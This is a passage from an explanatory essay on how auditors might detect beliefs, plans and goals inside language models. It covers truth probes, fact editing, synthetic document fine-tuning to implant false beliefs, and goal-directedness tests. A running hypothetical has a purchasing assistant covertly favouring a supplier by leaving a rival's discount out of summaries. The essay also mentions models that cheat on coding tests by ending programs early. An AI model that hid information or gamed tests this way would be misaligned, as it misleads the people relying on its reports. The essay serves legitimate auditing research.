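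Use means that the model should rely on the representation when it generates text. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model advising a customer who wants to save money and is choosing between a $50 and a $75 record player. The model recommends the $50 one because it is cheaper. The experimenter then shifts the activation for "75 is bigger than 50" towards "false". If the model now recommends the $75 player "because it is cheaper", it was probably using that belief.

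This test is harder to interpret when nobody knows the model's goals. True beliefs help both a deceiver and an honest adviser, but they use them for different ends, so changing a belief may affect their behavior differently. If the assistant just wants A to win, making it believe that A is unreliable might only lead it to choose its arguments more carefully.

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested all four conditions. They trained linear probes on the main activation vector and on single attention heads, which are the parallel units within an attention block. Large models met the accuracy condition well, and steering along the probes' directions reliably changed behaviour, which supports the use condition. Coherence was only moderate. The models also met the uniformity condition, because probes trained on diverse data found directions that worked consistently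 across subjects. The results were particularly encouraging for single heads.

The moderate coherence matters most for the auditor's question, because if rewording a statement changes its score, the direction is partly tracking the wording rather than the proposition it expresses. The uniformity result is also weaker than it may sound, because training on many subjects favours a probe that works on all of them. A direction learned from one subject that also worked on an unrelated one would be better evidence that the model itself uses the same mark across subjects.

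Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have propositional attitudes on some philosophical accounts, such as minimal functionalism. Functionalists identify a belief by the role it plays, so they do not require an inner sentence. A state might also meet all four conditions but be something the model merely accepts rather than believes. Friedman and Duede raised this objection to lists of this kind.

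The conditions are still useful when coherence is imperfect. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) treats departures from coherence as something to measure, and distinguishes the strength of a belief from its stability among related beliefs. For example, the assistant might give the same high score to "A is reliable" and "A is based in Leeds", yet drop the first much more readily when it reads something new.

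### What a truth score leaves out

Suppose the auditor has a truth direction that meets all four conditions. The auditor writes "Supplier A is more reliable than supplier B", runs the sentence through the assistant and gets a high score. This is some evidence that the assistant believes the statement, at least while it is considering it. But the auditor had to supply the statement, because the direction only indicates whether the assistant treats a given sentence as true. It can't list what else the assistant believes.

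The auditor could have a program generate millions of statements about suppliers and score them all. That might uncover an unsuspected belief about A's warranties, but only if the program's templates included warranties. It would not reveal which of the high-scoring beliefs affected a recommendation. Reading the direction during a real tender would not help much either, because a high value at some token would suggest that the assistant was treating something as true, but the auditor would still have to work out what it was.

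The score also does not show that the assistant had stored the belief. It may have formed the judgement for the first time on reading the sentence, perhaps by recalling a few delivery records and combining them, much as a person does when asked whether there are elephants on Jupiter. A stored belief and a fresh inference could produce the same activations at the last token, so even a perfectly accurate probe could not distinguish them.

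Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) found in *Truth-value judgment in language models* that a truth probe's score for a statement also depends on preceding sentences that bear on it. We should expect this of beliefs, since they ought to change with evidence. But a score taken after A's brochure may reflect the brochure, while a score taken without any tender may miss a belief that the assistant forms only when it reads one. The auditor should therefore score the same statement with no context, after the brochure, and after a full tender.

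### Why dictionaries of features list mostly concepts

With a sparse autoencoder, the auditor seems not to need a prepared statement. The auditor can run one on the assistant's activations during a tender and see which dictionary entries are active. Chalmers uses the term "thought logging" for the more ambitious project of recording all of a system's important propositional attitudes as they occur. A line in such a log might read "Judge (credence 0.8): If I move Qf8, I will win".

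Existing dictionaries fall well short of this because most of their identifiable entries stand for concepts. One reason is the number of possible propositions. Comparing 1,000 suppliers on 50 qualities takes only 1,050 concepts, but there are 1,000 × 999 × 50, or nearly 50 million, possible statements such as "X is more reliable than Y". That is more than the 34 million entries in the dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, which had to cover every subject the model knows. That dictionary was also missing some concepts, with entries for only just over half of London's boroughs.

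Dictionary training also favours concepts. An autoencoder that can use only a few entries at a time gains most from entries that are useful in many texts, so it is more likely to learn one for *reliable*, which helps with thousands of documents, than one for "A is more reliable than B", which would help with hardly any. It also processes one token's vector at a time, so it can miss a proposition that depends on how tokens are related. If a model binds Greg to Italy by giving two tokens similar binding vectors, the entries active at each token would include *Greg* and *Italy* but could easily omit the connection.

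Some dictionary entries may be exceptions. Chalmers mentions one that seems to encode that a piece of code is unsafe, which is closer to a proposition, and he thinks some may encode attitudes such as uncertainty. He also suggests combining dictionaries with binding probes. For the purchasing assistant, the dictionary might show that *A*, *B* and *punctual* were active, and a binding probe might show that *punctual* went with *A*. The auditor would then have a statement that nobody had to think of in advance, and could use a truth direction to test whether the assistant believed it or had only read it.

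## Changing one belief to see whether it is stored separately

A truth probe can't distinguish a stored belief from one the model has just inferred, but changing the model's weights can help tell them apart. If stored beliefs are what Ramsey and colleagues call "functionally discrete", an experimenter should be able to change one without changing the others.

But when a belief changes, its consequences should change too. Someone who comes to believe that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome should stop recommending it to visitors to Paris. An edit can fail in two ways. It may change too much, so that the model also places the Louvre in Rome, which lowers specificity. Or it may change the answer to only one wording of the question, which lowers generalisation.

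### Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome

The best-known method of editing a single fact comes from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They worked mainly with GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights that is tiny by today's standards. Their method starts with causal tracing, which looks for the place where the model recalls a fact. For the Eiffel Tower, it would take three runs:

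1. **Clean run.** The model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and predicts "Paris". The experimenter records all the activations.
2. **Corrupted run.** The experimenter adds random noise to the vectors for "Eiffel Tower", and the probability of "Paris" falls.
3. **Restored run.** The experimenter repeats the corrupted run but sets one activation vector back to its clean value. If "Paris" recovers, that vector carried information that the model needed.

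The effect of a vector is the probability of "Paris" with that vector restored, minus the probability in the corrupted run. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the original answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that position, the feed-forward blocks contributed much more than the attention blocks. Meng and colleagues inferred that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers work like a lookup table, in which the key is a vector for the subject and the block's output is the stored information about that subject.

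Their editing method, ROME, rewrites one entry in this table. The key k is the average activation at the end of "Eiffel Tower" in a range of texts. The value v is an output that makes the model predict "Rome" while it still treats the tower as the same kind of thing. If W is the block's weight matrix and C summarises the keys that the block usually receives, the new matrix is

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

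Multiplying by k gives Ŵk = Wk + (v − Wk) = v, so the tower's key now produces the new value. Any key q for which (C⁻¹k)ᵀq = 0 produces the same output as before. The outputs for other keys change a little, and the formula minimizes the total change.

Meng and colleagues tested the method on thousands of false statements. They counted an edit as successful if it made the new answer more probable than the old one. They also checked whether the old answer stayed more probable for neighbouring subjects, such as other sights in Paris.

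| Method, on GPT-2 XL | Edited statement gives new answer | Paraphrases give new answer | Neighbours keep old answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on the size of the change | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Plain fine-tuning spread the change too far and limited fine-tuning did not spread it far enough, while ROME nearly avoided both failures. ROME's edits also affected the model's free writing. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model wrote that he had invented the first vaccine, but it did not place Robert Millikan, another physicist, in medicine. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) compared a model's internal features before and after an edit that moved the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome. Features for Roman history, mythology and the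 Church appeared, and features for French history disappeared. These changes suggest that the model inferred consequences from the edited belief, but the same features might accompany any mention of Rome.

### Where the edit stops

Meng and colleagues reported that changing both "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" takes two edits, because the model stores them separately. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) tested this limit more widely. ROME scored much lower on symmetry (reversed statements) and synonymy than on the edited statements, both in GPT-2 XL and in the newer LLaMA-2 7B. In one of the paper's examples, an edit makes the model advise someone with a toothache to see a lawyer instead of a dentist. If the edit had changed the model's view of dentists, the model should give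 the same advice to someone who mentions a sore tooth. The paper concludes that what ROME edits looks more like "at-times brittle patterns of token expression" than like knowledge.

The high paraphrase scores are compatible with this, because a paraphrase about the Eiffel Tower still contains the tower's name, which the model uses to look up the altered entry. A question about the sights of Rome doesn't contain the name, so the model may never use that entry. The association ROME changes is fairly separable, but it works like a one-way link from a name to an answer, not like a sentence with reusable parts.

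However, the edit may have missed the original belief. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that causal tracing does not indicate which layer to edit. It interprets this to mean that the two methods have different purposes: tracing identifies activations that carry a fact during recall, while editing changes weights to force a new answer. A successful edit therefore doesn't show that the fact was stored in the edited weights, and a one-way edit is only weak evidence that the model's own knowledge is one-way. The reversal curse is better evidence, because it affects facts that models learn in ordinary training.

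### What a correct edit would change

To score an edit, a tester has to decide which other answers ought to change. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024), by Peter Hase and colleagues, lists twelve open problems, one of which is that some edits have many unknown consequences. If the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, engineers may have moved it there, or Gustave Eiffel's company may have built it there. The tower would have been the centrepiece of the Paris exhibition of 1889 only in the first case, and the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" doesn't specify which case is true. Philosophers who study belief revision face the same difficulty with people, since someone who learns that one belief is false can often restore consistency by giving up any of several others.

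If an edited model misses an implication, the reason may therefore be the tester's assumptions about what else would change. But "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" and "Rome is where the Eiffel Tower is" express the same proposition whatever the tester assumes. So failing to carry an edit over to a reversed or synonymous sentence is stronger evidence against a stored proposition than failing to draw an implication. Hase and colleagues also question whether language models have editable beliefs, and a test cannot show that they do if its scoring assumes it.

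### Training on documents that presuppose a falsehood

Researchers can reduce the ambiguity by implanting a false claim together with its background and likely consequences. In synthetic document fine-tuning, they first describe a world in which all of this is true. A language model then turns the description into thousands of news articles, textbook passages and other documents that take the claim for granted, and the researchers fine-tune the target model on them. Some researchers also use the technique to build test models with planted objectives.

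In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked how deep such beliefs go. They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. For each fact, they trained the model on 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens, mixed with as many ordinary web pages. They compared this with putting the false fact in the model's instructions, using the best of 20 persuasive prompts, and with inserting it through AlphaEdit, a more recent method of editing weights directly.

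The researchers measured three things. The first was generality, which is whether the model uses the implanted claim in other tasks. A model trained to believe that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F might have to program a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, or estimate the bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast hot ovens wear out. The second was robustness, which is whether the belief survives a challenge. The researchers told the model that its training had included something false, asked it to find the errors in a text containing the claim, and had a second model argue against the claim for four turns. The third was how closely the model's activations for implanted claims resemble those for ordinary knowledge, which they tested with truth probes.

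AlphaEdit performed poorly throughout. It often implanted one aspect of a story without the others, though the comparison put it at a disadvantage because the researchers had to cut each story into single-sentence edits. Prompting worked well in the tests of generality, but the prompted model tended to stop asserting the claim when challenged. Document training worked well both in the tests of generality and under challenge, except with claims that contradicted basic knowledge.

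Ordinary truth probes did not distinguish prompting from document training, because with either method they usually classified the implanted claim as true and the original fact as false. Slocum and colleagues therefore tried a stricter test on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones, and added 20 topics they had not implanted. They trained probes to separate true from false on 59 of the 60 topics, then tested them on the topic left out.

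| Kind of false fact | Example | After document training, survives challenges | Stricter probes recognise it as false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Mostly | No |
| Event before it ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Mostly | Two facts of five |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly | Yes |
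| Blatant error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Less often | Yes |

The stricter probe may have detected the style of the synthetic training documents rather than disbelief by the model. It relied partly on features for hypothetical situations and for how normal a text seemed, and the documents contained an unusually large number of words expressing surprise.

A claim's prior plausibility, measured as the probability that the untrained model gave to the false answer, accounted for roughly 60% of the variation between facts on most measures. Beliefs typically appeared after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents. Once implanted, they were hard to remove through reasoning. In Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, up to 1,200 tokens of critical thinking made almost no difference, and the model changed its position partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases.

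### One belief or many lessons?

Some of these results support the view that the belief is stored as a proposition. The training documents were all in English, but the models gave the same false answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, so the training had not just linked particular words. Models that believed in the inverse cube law also changed their estimates of how likely astronomers are to find exoplanets.

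Another experiment suggests that the consequences don't follow automatically. Slocum and colleagues varied the diversity of the documents while keeping their number at 40,000. Models trained only on paraphrases of the story did about as well on direct questions as models trained on varied documents, but much worse on indirect ones. A system that stored the claim as an inner sentence, and could use it as a premise wherever it was relevant, should not need so much variety. Perhaps varied documents teach many separate associations that together resemble one belief, or perhaps they teach the model to retrieve a single stored content in more situations. Davies's common-cause test could help decide between these explanations. An experimenter would look for a component whose removal restores the truth about oven temperatures, safety rules and maintenance budgets all at once.

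Document training also affects a model's answers on unrelated topics. One model learned a false story about the approval of Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, and then mentioned the drug when asked about careers in health policy. Mixing web pages into the training data reduced this, as did starting each synthetic document with a special tag, which taught the model to associate the story with the tag. *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* (2026), by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes the opposite problem, in which models could recall an implanted fact when asked directly but often did not use it while working on a task. For example, a document saying that European regulators prefer defensive programming might not affect how a model rewrites TypeScript code. Documents about rewriting TypeScript for European regulators worked better.

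Researchers also don't know how well these tests distinguish believing from pretending. In *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief*, a model that was only told to pretend that honey spoils quickly scored 100% on four measures from an earlier study of document training. Slocum and colleagues found that pretending did well on direct questions but collapsed when they told the model to scrutinise its reasoning, so their harder tests detect some pretence. But researchers can't independently confirm that an implant has worked because, as *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* points out, they have to check an implanted belief with essentially the same methods they would use for any other.

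### Implanted beliefs put to harder tests

Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents that stated a claim and also warned that it was false. The models tended to learn the claim as true, an effect the researchers call negation neglect. One claim was that the singer Ed Sheeran had won the Olympic 100 metres. When a user who runs the distance in 12 seconds asked who would win a race between them, the models expected Sheeran to win "by a massive margin", according to the news article *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*. Adding specific corrections, such as the name of the real winner, only reduced the average rate of belief across six claims to 39.9%.

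The models seem to have kept the content and lost the warning that it was false. If training copied sentences into the model with their structure intact, the warning should have survived. Models are able to represent the negation, since Mayne and colleagues found that they can learn solutions that include it, but these solutions are unstable under further training. Mayne and colleagues argue that training is biased towards representing claims as true.

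In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested whether an implanted belief would affect what a model learned next. Models that learn to cheat on programming tasks, for example by ending the program before any test runs, can start to behave badly in general. Telling them during this training that cheating is acceptable prevents the bad behavior from spreading. Jose and Stastny tried to implant this belief before the training, with about 56,000 documents. Llama 3.3 70B then endorsed it when asked directly, applied it in related tasks and defended it in debate. Yet after learning to cheat, it was more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 over four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 over five runs without the documents.

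A second set of documents linked cheating with judging actions by their consequences. As intended, models trained on these documents judged actions this way more often after they learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny suggest that document training can add a new association but struggles to override an old one. If so, the model held the implanted belief alongside the association it was meant to replace, much as Ben may have two contradictory beliefs about the bridge. That would be a kind of separability, but it wouldn't help an engineer who wants to remove the old state. The result doesn't prove that the model lacked the belief, because training adjusts weights to increase a reward, and this need not involve any inference the model would make. The experiment also covered only one model and one set of tasks.

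*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) presents a method that doesn't require training a new model for each claim. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document preceded by a tag containing the fact. They then put a new false fact in the tag and counted how often the model acted on it without mentioning where it came from. On simple questions, this rate rose from 9% in the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. Training also made words such as "false" and "wrong" much less prominent when the researchers translated the model's activations into vocabulary.

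Since the weights had never stored the new facts, the training must have changed how the model treats whatever is in the tag. That resembles a general way of putting contents into Fodor's belief box. But the score also rises if the model just stops citing its source, and the model gave up these beliefs under pressure more easily than beliefs from separate training. Separate training on documents about a single false fact, however, made models worse at telling real things from invented ones. Questions about the fact itself would never reveal this failure of specificity.

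### The comparison with people

*How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief* describes models as having a collection of "belief-like behavioral tendencies" and adds that humans are obviously like this too. One of Slocum and colleagues' models used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but recognised it as false when asked to criticise a text. If applying a belief in some situations but not others ruled out having it, people would have few beliefs. Ben read that the bridge was closed and drove towards it anyway, and people who can name the capital of Mongolia may hesitate when asked which country Ulaanbaatar is the capital of.

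The reply works best where a reminder helps. Apollo's models had the fact but lacked a cue, which is how a representationalist would explain Ben. The reply works less well for negation neglect. In the online discussion of *Negation Neglect*, a commenter objects that people sometimes come to believe what they have heard denied, but not in general, and that nobody finishes reading about the experiment convinced that Sheeran won a medal. The reply also doesn't show whether beliefs take propositional form, because representationalists and dispositionalists can both explain patchy belief. For example, *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* found that the effects of training on liberal or conservative conversations weakened as questions became more distant in meaning, which either account could explain.

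An auditor could use document training on a copy of the purchasing assistant, with thousands of documents describing supplier A missing its deadlines. The auditor would then check whether the copy insures against late delivery by A, whether it names A when asked which suppliers deliver late, and whether it still gives the right address for A's head office and the right record for B. If the copy passes these checks and no longer favours A in tenders, a belief about reliability probably supported the preference. If it passes and still favours A, a goal or a tilt is more likely, although the old belief could have survived beneath the new one. If it fails, the training did not implant the belief as intended, and the tender results are not evidence either way. The auditor also needs a second copy, trained on as many documents about how much people dislike A's logo. If that copy also stops favouring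 A, the training has lowered A's standing in general, and the first copy's change is only weak evidence that the preference depended on a belief about reliability.

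## Looking for goals and plans

If the auditor trains a copy of the assistant to believe that supplier A misses its deadlines, and the copy still favours A, the assistant may have the goal that A wins, or merely a bias towards A. It may also make plans, such as leaving supplier B's discount out of a summary.

Plans and goals may differ in form. To carry out a plan over several sentences, a model has to make the early words fit the later ones, which it could do by representing the later ones in advance. A goal doesn't require an active state at any particular moment. The goal of A's success, for example, could be just a pattern in the results of the assistant's recommendations.

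### A word chosen before the line begins

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic looked for planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku as it wrote rhyming couplets. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It could have looked for a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line, or picked "rabbit" first and written a line that led up to it.

The researchers traced which features contributed to the word "rabbit". Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" had activated features for several possible end words, including "rabbit" and "habit". These word features were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

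The researchers then changed these features to see whether the model used them. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model changed the middle of the line to suit "habit", so the planned word affected more than the rhyme. They also added a feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 randomly chosen poems. The model ended the next line with that word in 70% of cases. For example, it had followed a line about moonlight with "Illuminating the peaceful night", but with "green" added it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

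These experiments show that the model can write towards an end word that is already in place, but not that it usually plans one. The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their tool may have missed planned words in the rest, or the model may sometimes improvise.

A word can't be true or false, so "rabbit" is not a proposition. "The next line will end in 'rabbit'" is a proposition, but the model seems to represent only part of it explicitly. The rest depends on where the feature is active and what the network does with it there. Changing the features affected the line's ending only when the change was made at the line break. The feature for "green" also responds to the word "green" in ordinary text, so an auditor who saw it on a list of active features would have to know what happens at line breaks to recognise it as part of a plan.

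### Five marks of intention

A belief is supposed to fit the world, while an intention is supposed to make the world fit it. If the assistant believes that its summary omits B's discount and then finds the discount there, it should give up the belief. If it intends to omit the discount and finds it there, it should delete the discount from the summary.

In the AITEC Philosophy Podcast interview *Do Language Models Have Intentions?*, the philosopher Iwan Williams compares states inside language models with human intentions. He considers planned end words and function vectors, which Eric Todd and colleagues describe in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*. If a model reads "rich, poor, young, old, up", it continues with "down". Todd and colleagues found that a few attention heads carry a compact vector for the task, here finding opposites. Adding this vector while the model reads only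 "common" makes it answer "rare". Williams and Tim Bayne suggest in *Chatting with Bots* (2024) that such vectors may play part of the role that intentions play in guiding action.

Williams uses five properties that philosophers associate with intentions:

| Property | What it means in a person | How well the model's states match |
|---|---|---|
| Directive function | The state serves to bring something about | Partly |
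| Distality | It can concern the near or the distant future | Fairly well, over short spans |
| Abstraction | It can be detailed or leave the details open | Fairly well |
| Commitment | It settles on one option and resists reconsideration | Poorly |
| Planning | It leads to suitable means and rules out conflicting intentions | Fairly well for planned words |

The doubts about directive function come partly from how models learn. A heart has the function of pumping blood because pumping blood helped the animal's ancestors survive. But a model that has only learned to predict the next word of existing texts has never been selected for what it writes. A state that steers its writing might do so only as a side effect of being useful for prediction. Williams thinks that some other kinds of training, in which models generate text, could give such states a directive function in the fuller sense.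 Another reason for doubt is that the same state can be active while a model is reading a prompt, when there is no output for it to direct.

Commitment is the weakest match because "rabbit" and "habit" are active together, and both influence the line. Someone who intends to have lunch with a friend doesn't normally also intend to leave town that morning. The model also draws its words at random from a probability distribution, so it might end the couplet with "rabbit" in seven runs out of ten and another word in the rest. However, some of the commitment may come from the text, because few words other than "rabbit" will fit once the model has written "His hunger was like a starving".

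Williams concludes that these states resemble intentions in some ways and not in others, and that there may be no clear answer to whether they are intentions. The lack of commitment matters most to the auditor. A feature for leaving out B's discount might be active alongside one for mentioning it, so an auditor who found the first would have reason to check the summary but would not know what the assistant was going to write.

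The auditor might also find a plan in one kind of document and miss it in another. Opielka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) found in *Causality ≠ Invariance* that function vectors for the same concept are nearly perpendicular if one comes from open-ended questions and the other from multiple-choice questions. Claude 3.5 Haiku does share some task features across languages, however. When the Anthropic researchers replaced its features for "antonym" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, the model gave synonyms in French and Chinese too, though they had to apply the new features at about six times their normal strength.

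Opielka and colleagues also found more stable vectors, which they call concept vectors. These come from different attention heads and, they report, do not drive performance on the task. An auditor who found the same direction for "favour A" in summaries and scoring sheets might therefore have found one that the assistant doesn't act on.

### A model crossing a grid

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a longer task than writing one rhyming line. They had the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B move through a grid of walls and open squares to a goal square marked G. They showed it the whole grid and told it to reach G in as few steps as possible, choosing one move at a time. It made the best available move every time on open grids, but only 67% of the time in the densest mazes.

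A model that makes poor moves may still have a goal and just be bad at mazes, so Arghal and colleagues also tested what distracted it. Some grids had a key but no door for it to open. The model picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. When two paths were equally short and one contained a useless key, the model took the key in 67% of runs.

The model's behavior looks more like a bias toward keys than a goal of collecting them. The grids with two paths might suggest such a goal on their own, but a model with that goal should have collected far more than 17% of the keys in the other grids. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the bias comes from training, since keys usually mean progress in games. The instructions may also have contributed, because they explained that keys open doors and stressed picking up the key first.

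The researchers then looked for a map of the grid in the model's activations. They trained probes to tell, from the activations at the end of the prompt and a square's coordinates, whether the square held the model's position, the goal, a wall or open space. On 11-by-11 grids, a probe with a hidden layer of 1,024 units was right about 76% of the time, while a linear probe was right only 39% of the time. Even on the largest grids, the probe with the hidden layer placed the goal within two steps of its true position on average, though it often missed walls. That probe may have computed some of the map itself instead of reading it from the activations.

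If the model acts on this map, some of its mistakes should be moves that would be good if the slightly wrong map were accurate. Arghal and colleagues worked out the best moves on each decoded map and compared them with the model's actual moves.

| Grid | Moves that were best on the real grid | Moves that were best on the decoded map | Mistakes on the real grid that were best on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
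| 7 by 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 11 by 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 15 by 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

Over all grid sizes, 82.5% of moves were best on the decoded map, which is consistent with the model acting on something like it. But about 87% were best on the real grid, so the real grid predicted the model's moves slightly better. The last column is also hard to interpret without knowing how many mistakes would look sensible on a map with random errors. The decoded maps did better than the real grid when the researchers allowed several possible positions for the model and the goal, but this also gave each move more chances to count as correct.

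To look for plans, the researchers trained a decoder to predict the model's next ten moves at once from its activations. The decoder got the first move right 41.5% of the time using activations from before the model reasoned about its move, and 66.5% using activations from afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. The higher figure may partly reflect what the model had just written in its reasoning. Using the activations from before reasoning, the decoder got the first five moves all right 7.3% of the time. Guessing each move separately would give 0.1%, but that baseline is too low because paths often continue in one direction. If a fifth of paths began with five identical moves, a decoder that picked a direction at random and repeated it would be right 5% of the time. The results are therefore good evidence for a planned next move but weak evidence for a long plan, which the model hardly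 needed because it could reason again at every step.

Finally, the researchers replaced activations from one run with activations from another where the goal or the model's position differed. Replacing them in a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts. Replacing them in all layers at once did change it, both at the tokens that described the grid and at those just before the answer. The information therefore seems to be spread over many layers. But replacing every layer at the grid's tokens is almost the same as showing the model a different grid, so that result is weak evidence about where the model stores its map.

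Even a perfect map would show where the model believes G is, but it would not contain the goal in the sense that matters to an auditor, which is a state that represents reaching G as something to bring about. None of the probes looked for such a state, and the instructions told the model to reach G in every run.

### Whether a network has a place for its goal

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) argue that looking for such a state is usually a mistake. They are responding to the argument that training will probably produce AI systems that only pretend to share our goals, because so many different goals would give a system a reason to pretend. They reply, in part, that this argument assumes a system's goal exists before its behaviour and explains it, a view they call "goal realism". On one version of this view, a network has a "goal slot" and a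 separate engine that pursues whatever the slot contains.

Belrose and Pope prefer "goal reductionism". On this view, a network learns many habits that different situations trigger, and people may find it convenient to sum these up as a goal. They point out that a system's goal can't change unless its behaviour would change in some possible situation, and take this as a sign that behaviour is more fundamental. But a goal realist would expect this too, because changing an inner state that causes behaviour should change what the system does in some situation. A critic in the essay's online discussion also objected that we could reduce goals to an internal mechanism instead of to behaviour. Heat, for example, is just the motion of molecules, but that motion is inside the kettle and explains why the water boils.

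They also argue that goal slots are inefficient. A network that could pursue any goal would have to keep information irrelevant to its current one, and could not take shortcuts that work only for that goal. Training a whole network for a task therefore usually works better than assembling it from reusable modules. The critic answered that evolution also shapes organisms as wholes, yet they still have separate organs. The efficiency argument is also weaker for language models, because they are trained to be flexible enough to do different tasks depending on the prompt.

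Belrose and Pope also argue that an inner goal might not matter even if it existed. They imagine a hospital system in which a language model proposes N plans for an operation, a classifier estimates how likely each is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. The classifier looks like a goal of avoiding lawsuits, but the system doesn't cleverly pursue fewer lawsuits at any value of N, for instance by blackmailing the hospital's management. If N is 1, the classifier makes no difference. If N is enormous, the system will find plans that exploit the classifier's errors, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating.

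The example shows that an auditor who finds an inner score can't assume that the system as a whole pursues what the score measures. The score can still affect what the system does. With N at 100, replacing the classifier with one that estimated each plan's cost would change which operations the hospital performed, so an engineer who wanted to change the system's behaviour would need to know about the classifier.

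In their last argument, Belrose and Pope respond to Fodor, who argued that thoughts are inner sentences. Fodor had asked whether a frog that snaps at flies is aiming at flies or at small black dots. Where most dots are flies, either aim would feed the frog equally well, so natural selection could not favour one over the other. Belrose and Pope answer that goals don't have such precise contents, and that evolution and training only need to produce the right behaviour in situations the system is likely to meet.

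An auditor also has to consider situations outside training, where two possible goals can lead to different behaviour. A later comment on the essay cites an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, who trained a program to play a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The program learned to go right and ignored the coin when it was elsewhere. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of training games was enough to correct this. The experiment supports Belrose and Pope's optimism about training, but it also shows that "get the coin" and "go right" are different policies even when they produce the same behaviour throughout training.

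Later evidence supports each side on different points. The planned word in a couplet works much like a goal slot, since replacing "rabbit" with "green" makes the same model write towards that word instead. So language models can separate an aim from the means of reaching it, at least over one line and when the aim comes from the text. The useless keys support the reductionists, because a habit led the model away from a clearly stated goal. Claude Mythos 5's tendency to continue whatever it was doing in the cybersecurity exercise also supports them.

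None of this shows whether a goal that persists across conversations has a slot in the weights. Researchers have tested auditors on models with planted objectives, but these may be easier to find than objectives that arise on their own. The critic who defended inner mechanisms still thought Belrose and Pope's main point was probably mostly true of current language models.

### Telling a goal from a policy that favours A

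If the assistant has the goal that A wins, it should stop recommending A when doing so would make A lose. The auditor could announce that whichever supplier the assistant ranks first will get a small trial order and be excluded from the main contract. An assistant that wants A to win the main contract should then rank B first, while one with only a tendency to recommend A should still rank A first. An assistant that believes A is the better choice for the company might also rank B first, to keep A eligible for the main contract, so the test works only once the auditor has ruled out that belief.

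In a second test, the auditor could tell the assistant that A already has the contract and that the summary is only for the archive. The goal would then give the assistant no reason to leave out B's discount, but a habit of leaving it out should continue. The result would be less decisive if the assistant might also aim to improve A's chances next year.

Both tests require the assistant to understand how its ranking affects the award. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) formally defines intention for AI systems under a similar assumption, that the system uses a causal model of its surroundings in a robustly optimal way, and acknowledges that it is unclear how far language models do. The auditor should therefore run the first test on another copy that has been explicitly told to win the main contract for supplier C. If that copy doesn't rank someone else first, the assistant's failure to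 do so for A would not count as evidence against a goal.

The auditor can then examine the assistant's activations. If the assistant represents a goal of favouring A, that representation should be active well before it recommends A, and in tasks where it favours A by different means, such as choosing the scoring rules, summarising B's offer and answering a manager's questions. A probe that only predicts that the assistant is about to recommend A would not help much, because the assistant must settle on A before it writes the name, whether it has a goal or only a tilt.

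In the most informative experiment, the auditor would replace the part of the assistant's state that stands for A with one that stands for C, similar to replacing "rabbit" with "green". If the assistant has a represented goal, it should start setting rules that suit C, leaving out the discounts of C's rivals and defending C to the manager. If it has only a policy made up of separate habits, no single replacement should redirect them all.

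If replacing the activations in one layer had no effect, the auditor could conclude little, since no single-layer change altered the grid model's behaviour either. Replacing them in every layer could make the assistant switch to C just by making it mistake A's offer for C's, so the auditor should check that it still reports both firms' prices and delivery records correctly after the change. If it does, and it now favours C in all of these tasks, it probably has a state that represents which supplier should win.

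## Testing for traits produced by training

If no single replacement makes the assistant favour C in every task, the auditor may be observing a trait. Training can produce unintended traits, and the best-studied case involved training on computer code.

### Insecure code and broad misconduct

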